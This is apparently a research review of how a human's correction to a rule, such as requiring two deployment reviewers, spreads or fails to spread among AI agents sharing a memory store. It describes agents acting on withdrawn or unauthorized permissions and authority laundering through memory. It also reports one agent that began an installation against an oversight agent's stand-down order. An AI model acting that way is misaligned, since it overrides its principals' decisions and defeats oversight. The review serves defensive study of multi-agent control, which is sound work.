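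The short delay also depends on a setting that makes the writing agent wait while the service processes the entry. The wait was typically about 1.8 seconds in the contradiction experiment, but the slowest 1% of writes took 19 seconds or more. If the executor doesn't wait for confirmation, it may act as if its peers can already find a rule that isn't yet available to them.

The 117 of 120 result is close to a best case for reach. The siblings searched with the text of the fact itself, but a peer at work would have to search without having seen the new rule. The facts were also new and deliberately distinct, so no earlier versions competed with them. In a real store, withdrawn rules can compete with the rules that replaced them. In another test of the same service, agents also searched with each entry's own text but missed 4 of 28 entries they had permission to read.

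Permissions can also hide the correction from other agents. The researchers' design lets an agent save an entry for itself, for its team or for the whole organisation. If the executor saves the two-reviewer rule only for itself, other agents' searches won't find it.

### Whether a peer's search brings it up

Another agent's search has to resemble the correction closely enough for the shared memory to return it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on cases where the request doesn't closely resemble the relevant memory. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many sessions later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds, so a search based on the request is unlikely to return the allergy.

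The researchers tested six memory systems, all with the same language model. When asked directly about the stored facts, the systems recalled between 76% and 100% of them. With the indirect requests, they delivered the relevant fact to the model in at most 12.0% of tasks, and at most 14.4% of the answers took proper account of it. The second figure can be higher because models sometimes give a suitable answer without the fact. When the researchers placed the fact directly in the prompt, the same model succeeded in 84.0% of tasks. So the model could usually make the connection when it had the fact, but the search seldom retrieved it.

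Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, discarding 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were too similar, so their figures don't measure how often searches fail in ordinary use. The deployment rule would often be easier to find, since a request like "can I deploy after one approval?" closely resembles it. But a peer told to "get the login fix to customers before lunch" might never search for a rule about reviewers. So asking each peer how many reviewers a deployment needs is a poor test of whether the correction has reached it, because the question prompts a search the peer might not make on its own.

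Less extreme tests also find that stored information often isn't retrieved. *MemAudit* (2026) found this by comparing what was in a memory with what the system's normal search returned. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents have to fill in a tool's settings from memory, found that missing evidence was the largest category of failure even for strong memory systems.

Agents may retrieve a correction and still not act on it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the latest value in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

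Some agents may stop reading the store altogether. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents that write to shared records, tested this by having one of four agents stop reading the shared record after its fifth step. The agent kept working from an old prompt, but its writes carried the current version number, so they passed the system's check for outdated work. A check like this confirms only the version an agent names when it writes, so it can't detect an outdated prompt.

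Surprisingly, results were corrupted in 40.6% of runs with up-to-date agents, against 29.1% with outdated ones. All four agents were writing to the same record, and when they all had the latest text they kept proposing the same change. The researchers call this set-up degenerate, so the result is weak evidence that an outdated agent does no harm. Duplicated proposals would matter much less for a changed rule, where every agent is supposed to do the same thing.

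### Sending the correction or leaving it to be looked up

The alternative to relying on searches is to send the new rule to every peer. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that early teams of agents mostly kept private memories and communicated by message. They repeated a lot of information and had to exchange many messages, especially as teams grew. Central stores reduced the duplication, but they became cluttered, agents competed to write to them, and there was poor control over who could read what.

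The big advantage of sending a correction is that a peer doesn't need to know there is something to look up. The best controlled evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who also tried keeping an up-to-date profile of the user in the prompt at all times. This raised success on the indirect requests to 68.8%, against 16.0% for the best search-based set-up. The test involved personal facts and single agents, so a team might see a different gain. The method also works only for a limited number of facts, since each one takes up space in every prompt, though a rule that applies to every deployment seems worth including.

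Sending has its own gaps, and they mostly concern agents that aren't running when the human makes the correction.

| Peer | If someone sends the rule | If the rule is only in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Is working and searches for deployment rules | Gets it once the message enters the prompt | Gets it if the search ranks it high enough |
| Is working but never searches | Gets it once the message enters the prompt | Misses it |
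| Is offline | Misses it unless the system holds the message | Can find it after restarting, if it searches |
| Joins the team next week | Misses it unless someone sends it again | Can find it, if it searches |

The executor may not have permission to send it, either. In MemClaw, an agent needs the highest trust level mentioned in the study to move an entry into another agent's memory. The researchers argue that sharing within a team should require only the permission that agents already need to write to the team's store.

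Several designs combine sending and searching. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) sends a notice only to agents whose area of work includes the changed item. This saves messages, but it depends on each agent's area being defined correctly. A documentation agent that occasionally runs the release script might never receive the new rule. *AgentFugue* (2026) puts short summaries of other agents' work into each agent's prompt and lets it fetch the full text when needed. A team could handle a correction the same way, with "deployments now need two reviewers" in every prompt and the exceptions available on request.

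A notice can also mark a peer's copy of a record as out of date, which forces the peer to read the record again. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes sending this notice either when someone starts to change a record or when the change is complete. It recommends waiting for completion by default, because agents may otherwise look for a new version that doesn't exist yet. Its other two methods need no notice. One makes a copy expire after a set time and the other after a set number of reads, whether or not the record has changed.

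Making copies of a rule expire after a set time would suit an offline agent. Its copy of the old rule would have expired by the time it returned, and it would get the corrected one provided the software makes it fetch a new copy. But a working agent can keep using the old rule until its copy expires. Agents can also keep using it when notices of the correction arrive late. In the *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* experiments, delayed updates let agents take invalid actions, while checks made just before acting prevented them.

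An operator who controls the scaffold could more simply add a rule this general to every agent's system instructions as well as to the store. Agents that were offline, join later or never search the store would then start with the two-reviewer rule in their prompts. An agent in the middle of a task might keep its old instructions until the scaffold reloads them, so the operator would still need to message or restart any agents already working.

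## Whether agents accept a correction passed on by a peer

Suppose the executor does tell its peers, including the reviewer agent, that deployments now need two reviewers. The reviewer agent didn't hear the human say this. The executor may be passing on a real decision, or it may have mistaken a question for an order, repeated a rule that no longer applies, or read the instruction on a web page. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording human authorization, points out that agents have no standard way to check whether a human authorized what another agent tells them to do.

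### The dilemma

The difficulty can be set out in four steps:

1. A peer usually gets the correction from another agent, not from the human.
2. The text it receives could be the same whether or not the human said it.
3. An agent that judges by the text alone must then treat genuine and false corrections alike.
4. So if it accepts relayed corrections, it accepts false ones too, and if it demands proof that the text can't supply, it rejects the human's real one.

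Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report. They then gave seven models a stored memory of the claim and a task that depended on it. An agent was supposed to act on the claim only if the user had made it.

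| What the agent received | Acted on unauthorized claims | Acted on authorized claims |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The bare claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with every memory labelled as its least trusted source | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
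| The claim with both the named source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

In the first three rows, the agents became more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. Each fall in unauthorized actions came with an equal fall in authorized ones. (Even the best rows stay near 54% because an action counted only if every detail of the tool call was right.)

The second step is the weakest. Zhan and colleagues deliberately made the texts identical, but a false correction in a real team may be oddly worded or implausible. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves that any check that reads only text is limited in how well it can tell a genuine record from one whose origin has been disguised. Within that limit, a peer could still do better than chance.

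How much proof a peer should want also depends on the cost of each mistake. If $p$ is the probability that the correction is genuine, accepting it has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of following a false correction and $c_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of ignoring a real one. Suppose an unnecessary wait for a second reviewer costs 1 and a deployment without a required review costs 9. Then a peer should accept "two reviewers are now required" if it is more than 10% likely to be genuine, but "one reviewer is now enough" only above 90%. So a team could let agents take relayed restrictions on trust and ask for proof of relayed permissions. This wouldn't settle every case, since a changed delivery address is neither, and a false order to stop work can be expensive.

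### How much weight agents give to a peer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a relay in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent receives the draft along with its own evidence. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering database queries, questions about several documents and reading comprehension. Five models, including gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, served as the second agent. The researchers first had each model answer from the evidence alone, and counted a task as solvable for that model if the model succeeded in at least two of three attempts.

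After seeing the draft, the models gave up a correct answer in 297 of 2,667 solvable tasks, or 11.1%. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. These totals include tasks where the draft was right, so the rate after a wrong draft must be higher. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers checked, the model had switched to the same wrong answer as the draft. The model often cited the right evidence in its written reasoning but still followed the draft.

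The models followed the draft's conclusion, and the draft's source seemed to make little difference. Correcting a wrong conclusion raised accuracy in all 11 combinations tested, and corrupting a right one lowered it in all 11. On the benchmark with enough data to tell, neither calling the draft an "unverified tool output" nor instructing the models to put the evidence first had a detectable effect.

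Deleting peer messages isn't a good solution, because many of them help. When a peer's draft was right, removing it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. On the database task, a filter that deletes suspicious drafts would help only if at least 66% of the drafts it deleted were wrong. On a benchmark where drafts were seldom wrong, the threshold was 94%.

In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of peers and their tone affect whether an agent adopts their answer. They put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite on simulated medical committees, where scripted peers asserted a wrong answer that the tested agent hadn't chosen alone. The agent adopted the answer in 0 of 20 cases when one peer stated it without giving reasons, and in 15 of 40 when two peers did. In a separate comparison over 100 cases, agents adopted a confident assertion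 42% of the time and a hedged one 14% of the time.

At first, only the executor supports a new correction, so the 0 of 20 looks discouraging. But in the study by Gong and colleagues, drafts from a single agent persuaded other models fairly often, perhaps because they included reasoning. Similarly, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that one peer whose reasons referred to the details of the patient's case was as persuasive as two peers with generic reasons. So the executor would probably do better to write "Since Tuesday, every production release needs two reviewers, because of last week's outage" than just "two reviewers now". However, the same details would also make a false correction more persuasive.

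Telling the committee to review its peers critically cut adoption of the wrong answer from 64% to 12%, and warning it that peers might be wrong cut adoption to 37%. The peers in these tests were always wrong, so more suspicion could only help. In a team where some corrections are real, a warning might lead agents to reject those too, since a general warning suppressed authorized and unauthorized actions equally in the second row of the table above.

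*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often peers led models to abandon correct answers or fix wrong ones. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. Giving a peer a title such as "team leader" also made models more likely to choose that peer's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

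Part of the gap between the two directions may exist because the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, and the peers offered no explanation that could help. The models also differed widely in how often they gave in to peers who all agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers, and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%.

### Blocking only the harmful changes

Ideally, an agent would change its mind when its peers are right and hold firm when they are wrong. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that this is harder than it sounds. Take all the cases where an agent changed its answer after hearing from peers. A change was harmful exactly when the first answer was correct:

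$$\text{harmful} = 1 \iff \text{first answer correct} = 1$$

So a filter that could pick out the harmful changes would also have to identify which first answers were right. If it uses only signals from the model, such as its stated confidence or internal activations, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals show when the model was right.

Hu measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct first answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. These signals were useful, but a filter strict enough to catch about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Changing the models' activations directly didn't help either, because although it made models revise more or less often, harmful and beneficial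 revisions rose and fell together.

The argument doesn't rule out filters that use outside information. Hu advises adding information before the agent decides, for example from retrieved evidence or an external verifier.

### From factual answers to human instructions

All four studies used questions with an answer key. A model can work out a fact from evidence, but it can't deduce how many reviewers the company requires today, because a human decides that. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents adopt human corrections.

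The direction of the results is still informative. A peer that has read the one-reviewer rule is like a model that has its own evidence, and the relayed correction contradicts that evidence. If the peer behaves like the models Gong and colleagues tested, it will sometimes follow the message instead of the rule. The human wants it to follow a real correction, but it is a security problem if the peer also follows fake ones.

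Hu's argument seems to apply more strongly to instructions than to facts. Accepting a relayed correction is a mistake exactly when the old rule still stands. A peer can be certain that the policy said "one reviewer" this morning and still not know whether a human changed it at noon. A model's confidence is at least some guide to whether it was right about a fact, but to find out whether an instruction has changed, the peer has to read the current policy or ask the human.

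### How a correction loses or gains authority

A peer may also receive a correction that misstates how strict the rule is. "The manager forbids deploying on one approval" can become "deploying on one approval is discouraged", and the peer may then decide that a release is urgent enough for an exception.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured how constraints weaken as agents pass them on. When agents received the original constraints directly, all of them survived and no agent took a forbidden action. After compression over several handoffs, the constraint was no longer binding in 97.2% of cases, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9%. Another kind of rewriting, "ownership deferral", removed the binding force less often (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). So agents sometimes behave cautiously without a binding rule, and a tester can't predict what they will do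 from the wording alone. In one example, an expired exception became a precedent for continuing.

*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, describes a user's explicit authority weakening, even without an attacker, as agents delegate an ordinary task to one another.

Copying a statement can also give it more authority. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), seven models kept records of who was allowed to do what, and other models acted on those records. In one test, people with no power to grant permissions restated one that had since been replaced. The records wrongly allowed 0.5% of the unauthorized requests without any restatements, 17.5% with two, and 13.4% with four. Across the study's three domains, the acting models carried out 99.0% of the requests that the records wrongly allowed. In the deployment team,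 a couple of casual remarks that "one reviewer is fine, as usual" might restore the old rule as an official permission.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, traced the sources of false approvals in summaries that agents wrote for their successors. Of 42 summaries containing a false approval, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by someone who couldn't approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". Agents also turned guesses into requirements. An agent would reason that it "might need approval" to publish, then list getting approval as the next step in its summary.

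These errors were uncommon. On new tasks, Chu found false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries from two small models, and false restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. These rates are minimums because the readers saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. False restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries when Chu replaced the system prompt's sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only the rules or the user's request create such requirements.

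An agent can misread a human's words before it passes them on to its peers. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been recommending a tool to the researcher in charge. The researcher said "continué", which in their usual speech meant roughly "keep talking". The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once, although a second agent responsible for oversight had told it to stand down. If it had told its peers that the researcher approved the installation, they couldn't have seen that the approval rested on a single ambiguous word.

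### Recorded origin

The peer faces this dilemma only if it has nothing but text to go on, so one remedy is to send the correction with a record of its origin. The last three rows of the table above show that this can work. Naming the source in ordinary prose helped a little. An explicit label stating whether the user had authorized the claim cut unauthorized actions to 5.8% or less, and the agents still acted on authorized claims. When Zhan and colleagues had a model assign the labels automatically as a system wrote its memories, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the number of authorized tasks completed hardly changed.

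A relayed correction could still fail under such a scheme. The policy that Zhan and colleagues used gives full authority only to a user's own statements, and less to an assistant's. If the executor writes "the human wants two reviewers", a peer following the policy wouldn't treat that as an order, because it comes from an assistant. The executor should therefore forward the human's original message, with the sender and time attached. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* goes further and requires that the check be given all the user's messages in order, which would also reveal a later message that retracts an earlier one.

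Cerruti and colleagues tested a strict filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. A correction that has passed through several agents could easily be deleted for the same reason.

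How well a label survives also depends on what copies it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through chains of five agents, each summarizing for the next. With text alone, 62.67% of claims kept their meaning to the end when all five agents used the same model, and 31.33% when they used different models. With a structured record of each claim's source, evidence and history, the figures were 96.95% and 95.73% respectively. But in the mixed chain, the Mistral model returned the full record in only 64.6% of cases, so ordinary software rather than a model should carry the label. The record also doesn't make a claim true, and would preserve an invented two-reviewer rule as faithfully as a real one.

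### Signed instructions

A digital signature gives stronger evidence of origin. The human's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the text of the instruction, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an agent changed "two reviewers" to "one reviewer", the check would fail. A peer could therefore verify a signed rule passed on by the executor without trusting the executor. *HDP* also proposes to record the scope of the human's permission and the chain of agents that passed it on. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) built a prototype of signed delegation records and tested it in live workflows with language models.

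This solves the dilemma only for corrections that humans sign. Someone who types "stop, get a second approval first" into a chat window probably won't sign it, and a peer that requires signatures would ignore the correction. The chat software could sign each message automatically, but it would also sign unclear messages such as "continué", which the agents would still have to interpret.

Nor does a signature stop agents from misunderstanding the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with some invented numbers. If each handoff has an 8% chance of widening a permission and nothing checks for it, the chance of an action outside the original permission after eight handoffs is

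$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^8 = 48.7\%$$

Checks on authority can reduce that figure. But the example also assumes a separate chance that an agent will reinterpret the goal at each handoff. That chance adds up to 34% after eight handoffs, and checks on authority don't change it.

Most importantly for corrections, a signature can't show that an instruction is still in force. Suppose the company signed the one-reviewer rule in January and the two-reviewer rule in October. Both signatures remain valid, so a peer that has only the January rule can verify it and then deploy on one approval. Version numbers help if the peer sees both rules, and an expiry date helps if someone knew in January when the rule would end. Otherwise the peer has to check, when it reads the rule, whether a newer one has replaced it. The strict filter that Cerruti and colleagues tried had the same weakness. Even when every permission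 cited someone entitled to grant it, the records wrongly allowed 5.4% of unauthorized requests, because they could be wrong about what the permission covered or whether it still applied.

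## Memory stores that return withdrawn instructions

A memory store could show whether a rule is still in force, which a signature can't. If someone has marked "one reviewer suffices to deploy" as withdrawn, the store can check that mark whenever an agent searches and leave the rule out of the results. Shen and colleagues tested whether five memory systems do this: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

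### Testing the five stores

The researchers loaded each store with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked it an ordinary question about the subject. They gave the text of the returned entries to a model, which chose between the action the old policy had allowed and a safe one. Nine models from six vendors each faced nine scenarios ten times, for a total of 810 trials per store and condition. Besides the deployment rule, the scenarios included old policies that let agents send personal data to outside vendors, read card numbers aloud, or delete all backups after a suspected breach.

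The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. In the first, they wrote both entries in the store's own format and explicitly withdrew the old one, which shows how the store handles a recorded withdrawal. In the second, they described the change only in ordinary prose, as a human might in conversation, and left the store's software to infer that the old policy was void.

| Store | Old policy explicitly withdrawn | Withdrawal described only in prose |
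|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Marks it but still returns it | Records the withdrawal in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0, default settings | Marks it and hides it | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, filter switched off | Marks it but still returns it | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Deletes it | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Deletes it | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Has no way to enter such a record | 6 of 9, but applications can't see the mark |

### Where revocation breaks down

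The most common failure was that the store never recorded the withdrawal. When the change was described only in prose, mem0, langmem and cognee kept both policies and marked neither as void, so a filter could not exclude the withdrawn one.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in another memory system, LightMem. Its benchmark has 400 invented histories in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without saying so. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. When LightMem stored the later remark, it looked up related entries, and the outdated one was among the top three in 60.5% of cases. But it classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. These conflicts are harder to detect than a plain statement that a rule has changed. Still, both studies suggest that a human who wants to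 withdraw a rule should use an explicit command and then check the entry.

Zep usually recorded the withdrawal but didn't pass that record to the application, so the application couldn't use it to filter out withdrawn instructions. The researchers could see the record only by reading Zep's underlying database. They tested the free Community Edition, which Zep no longer maintains. The company's hosted product does let an application request only facts with no end date, according to Zep's developer guide *Searching the Graph*. The text that the hosted product prepares for a model also includes each fact's dates, according to Zep's *Facts*.

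Graphiti recorded the withdrawal and let applications see it, but its ordinary search still returned the old policy. mem0 also returned the old policy, but only after the researchers switched off its filter. With its default settings, mem0 withheld every policy it had marked as withdrawn, so the claim in the study's abstract that "no system enforces revocation by default" is too strong.

mem0's default still has gaps that matter for a correction. As Mem0's *Memory Expiration* explains, an entry stays visible until the end of its expiry date in universal time. If an operator withdraws the one-reviewer rule at noon and enters today's date, agents can go on finding it until midnight UTC. mem0 also treats a date it can't read as no date at all, so a typing error could leave the old rule in force. And the filter applies to searches and lists but not to requests for one particular entry, so an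 agent that has saved the old rule's identifier can still fetch it.

Other systems rely on the application or a setting to keep withdrawn instructions from being returned. Cognee's *Fact Validity* describes a way to close an outdated fact while keeping it in the store, but warns that searches don't yet filter out closed facts. Closing a fact also works only with cognee's default database; with the others, the command logs a warning and saves nothing. By default, LangChain's langmem can update contradicted memories but not delete them.

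Shen and colleagues also found that some products behaved differently from their documentation, so a team would do well to test its own store. Testing need not be expensive, since all 49,121 calls to the deciding models in their project cost about $79.

### Why the old rule comes first

Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 both ranked the old policy above its replacement in all nine scenarios. The study reports this as 81 out of 81 cases for each store, but it counts each scenario once per model, and the models played no part in the search. The two stores also used the same embedding model. So the evidence is nine pairs of texts that two similar searches ranked the same way.

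Shen and colleagues attribute the ranking to wording, because they think similarity search favours absolute phrasing. The old policies tended to be more absolute, for example "must be blocked" where the replacement had "are monitored". The researchers didn't test this explanation by rewording the policies.

How the question is phrased also matters. Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each history. Some asked whether the old fact was still true ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). Others assumed it was ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The rest didn't mention it ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"). The table shows what LightMem's search returned and how often the final answer was wrong even though the newer remark was among the results.

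| The question | Old remark ranked first | New remark ranked first | Wrong answers when the new remark was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 88.2% | 5.2% | 56.1% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 84.5% | 7.5% | 99.0% |
| Doesn't mention the old fact | 25.5% | 20.2% | 78.6% |

Naming the old fact in a question was enough to bring it to the top of the search results, whether or not the question assumed it was still true. That assumption mainly affected the answer. It also misled models that received the whole history and didn't need to search. On conflicts over a single fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time when asked whether the old fact still held, but 30% of the time when the question assumed it did.

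This is a problem for a team because a peer that remembers the old rule is likely to build it into its searches. It might ask, "Maria has approved, so do we have the one review we need?", stating the old rule and assuming it still applies. The scaffold could instead make every agent search with a neutral question, such as "What are the current requirements for a deployment?", before it deploys. Neutral wording isn't a full solution, since LightMem's answers in the last row of the table were still mostly wrong. However, those questions were also hard because the model had to realise without any hint that the new remark was relevant.

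### How often agents act on it

Agents took the old action in 43.1% of trials on the two stores that returned the marked policy, but the rate varied widely. It was 77.8% (140 of 180 trials) in the deployment scenario, 94.4% with the policy on sending personal data to vendors, and zero with a policy on deleting audit logs.

Much of the variation between scenarios may come from the system instructions. Agents took the old action 81.0% of the time in the four scenarios whose instructions had no rule on the subject, and 12.9% of the time in the five whose instructions explicitly forbade it. Most of the violations in those five came from the scenario about deleting backups, and without it the rate was 4.6%. That scenario's rule was the only one with an exception, for cases with written approval from the head of information security, and its old policy was the only one that included a statement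 that it took precedence over other rules.

The two groups also differed in other ways. Models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions anyway, such as deleting audit logs, and no scenario was run both with and without its rule. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the instructions alone. It is still a reason to put the two-reviewer rule in every agent's system instructions as well as in the store, and to word any exception narrowly.

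The models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models did no better as a group. Shen and colleagues explain that nothing in the prompt showed which policy was current, so better reasoning couldn't identify it. The differences may also reflect how cautious each model was, because in every scenario the old policy permitted something harmful and the new one prohibited it. A model that always picks the cautious option would score perfectly without knowing which policy was in force. If a company relaxed a rule, for example from two reviewers to one, the same model might keep following the old rule. The study has no such scenario, so its figures apply only to corrections that tighten a rule.

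On some stores, agents also took the old action much less often when the researchers described the change in prose. On Graphiti, the rate fell from 44.2% to 10.0%. Perhaps the entries the software extracted from the prose still mentioned that one policy had replaced the other. On Zep, however, the rate was about 45%. If this explanation is right, the executor could help its peers by saving "Two reviewers are required to deploy; this replaces the one-reviewer rule" instead of the new rule alone. A peer that retrieved both entries could then tell which applied.

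### What stops the old action

Shen and colleagues tried several remedies on the two stores that had marked the old policy but still returned it.

| Remedy | Trials with the old action, out of 1,620 |
|---|---|
| None | 699 (43.1%) |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 603 (37.2%) |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 293 (18.1%) |
| Filtering marked entries out of the search results | 0 |
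| A "guard" placed between the agent and the store | 0 |

Telling the model to disregard superseded facts helped little because those facts weren't marked as superseded. With Gemma 3 27B, actions based on superseded facts even rose slightly, from 70 to 78 out of 180. The researchers didn't try including each entry's dates or status, as the hosted version of Zep does. That could well work better, because correct authority labels helped a lot in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues.

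The check on the chosen action did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the withdrawn policy, which a real system wouldn't have. Even with that help, it let an old action through in nearly one in five trials.

A further experiment tested a different kind of late check, a safeguard that refused dangerous commands. Agents received imitation tools, including a command line and a channel for sending data out, and a withdrawn policy that had allowed risky uses of them. They used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, with or without the safeguard. It refused a command in only 9 runs, because the old policy also allowed actions that the safeguard didn't class as dangerous. Filtering the old policy out of the search results cut the number of runs with dangerous tool use from 62 to 8.

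Checks on tools can still be useful. The safeguard looked for commands that are dangerous in general, whereas a deployment tool that counts approvals enforces the rule itself, so it would stop a peer from deploying on one approval whatever the peer had read. But few corrections are that easy to build into a tool.

Filtering was the simplest remedy that worked, and on mem0 it takes a single setting. It works only if withdrawn instructions are marked correctly and every agent's searches go through the filter.

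### A guard for unmarked entries

The researchers designed their guard for stores that don't mark withdrawn entries or don't show the mark. The guard reads the search results before the agent does and removes any entry the store has marked as revoked. If two of the remaining entries are about the same subject but contradict each other, it withholds the older one.

To judge whether two entries $x$ and $y$ share a subject, it reduces each to a set of significant words, $W(x)$ and $W(y)$, and calculates

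$$\text{overlap}(x,y) = \frac{|W(x) \cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)}$$

Two entries count as being about the same subject if their overlap is at least 0.45. Dividing by the smaller set lets a short new rule match a long old one. The entries count as contradictory if they contain opposite words from a fixed list, if both give quantities but share none, or if one has more negations than the other. "1 reviewer suffices to deploy" and "2 reviewers are required to deploy" would pass both tests, so the guard would withhold the older entry.

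The method needs dates to know which entry is older. When there were no dates, an early version used the order of the search results, assuming the first result was newer. On one store, this made it withhold the current policy and keep the withdrawn one, and the share of actions that followed the withdrawn policy rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries when it can't date them and reports the conflict to the application. It also stops withholding contradictory entries once it has removed about 60% of the results, since so many conflicts probably mean the test for contradictions is faulty.

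On marked entries the guard had to match the filter, since both read the same mark, so the test in which the change appeared only in prose is more informative. In that test, the guard reduced old actions from 518 to 451 in 4,050 trials, or by about 13%, compared with no remedy. On mem0 they fell from 5 and 24 of 810 in its two configurations to none, and on Zep they fell from 364 to 315. They rose slightly on two other stores, from 44 to 53 on cognee and from 81 to 83 on Graphiti. Most of the remaining old actions were on Zep, which splits a policy into several entries and revokes only some of them. The guard caught 4 of 14 revoked entries there.

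The guard also hid current facts. It withheld 22 of the 132 current entries in the results, or one in six, when the policy change was described only in prose, but none of 136 when the old policy had been explicitly withdrawn. Suppose the deployment team has one rule requiring 2 reviewers to deploy to production and another requiring 1 reviewer to deploy to a test server. Both are in force, but they share most of their words and differ in their numbers, so the guard would hide whichever is older. An agent about to release to production might then see only the rule for the test server. The guard therefore returns withheld entries separately, with a reason for each, and an application should show these to someone rather than discard them.

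Chao and colleagues look for contradictions earlier, when a new entry arrives. In their prototype, CUPMEM, a model compares the new entry with older ones it might affect, including entries on related subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it stale or record that the current position is unknown. Using GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM answered 68.0% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 8.7% when the same model read the history directly, with some unrelated conversations removed to fit the context window. CUPMEM scored 75 to 78% on questions that took an outdated fact for granted, but 32% and 43%, for the benchmark's two kinds of conflict, on questions that didn't mention the old fact. All the peers benefit from a single decision at this stage, but they are all misled if it is wrong.

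### When the reviewer reads the same store

Shen and colleagues tested whether a reviewer agent would catch an executor that follows a withdrawn rule, using three agents that shared one Graphiti store. The executor searched the store, chose an action and saved a note of its decision. The reviewer then searched with its own question about what the policy required, without seeing the executor's task or proposal, and the planner searched for what would apply to the next request. Each chose between the old action and the safe one. In a second condition the executor saved no note, and in a third every search excluded revoked entries.

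| Outcome | Ordinary search, with note | Ordinary search, no note | Filter on every search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor chose the old action | 354 of 810 | 360 of 810 | 0 of 810 |
| Reviewer also did, when the executor had | 341 of 354 (96.3%) | 294 of 360 (81.7%) | No cases |
| Reviewer did, when the executor had not | 17 of 456 (3.7%) | 14 of 450 (3.1%) | 0 of 810 |
| All three agents did | 337 of 810 | 278 of 810 | 0 of 810 |

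The reviewer almost never caught the error. The unfiltered store returned the old policy to it in every run, even though the reviewer and the executor asked different questions. The executor's note raised the reviewer's agreement from about 82% to 96%. When every search was filtered, no agent chose the old action. This result depends on the filter being in place before any agent acts on the old rule, because in a separate experiment agents followed notes of earlier decisions, which the filter does not remove.

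Shen and colleagues conclude that the store's contents cause the effect, however the roles are arranged. The filtered runs partly support this, since the agents took no old actions when the old policy was removed. But the store's contents can't explain why the agents agreed so closely. The store returned the old policy to the reviewer in all 810 runs, yet the reviewer took the old action in only 3.7% of the 456 runs where the executor had chosen safely.

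A better explanation is that the agents shared the same weakness. The study had 810 runs, which equals nine scenarios times nine models times ten trials. This implies that a single model played all three roles in each run, although the study doesn't state this. Most combinations of model and scenario in the main test also had the same outcome in all ten trials. If a model always follows the old deployment rule, it will do so both as executor and as reviewer, and the two agents will agree without either influencing the other.

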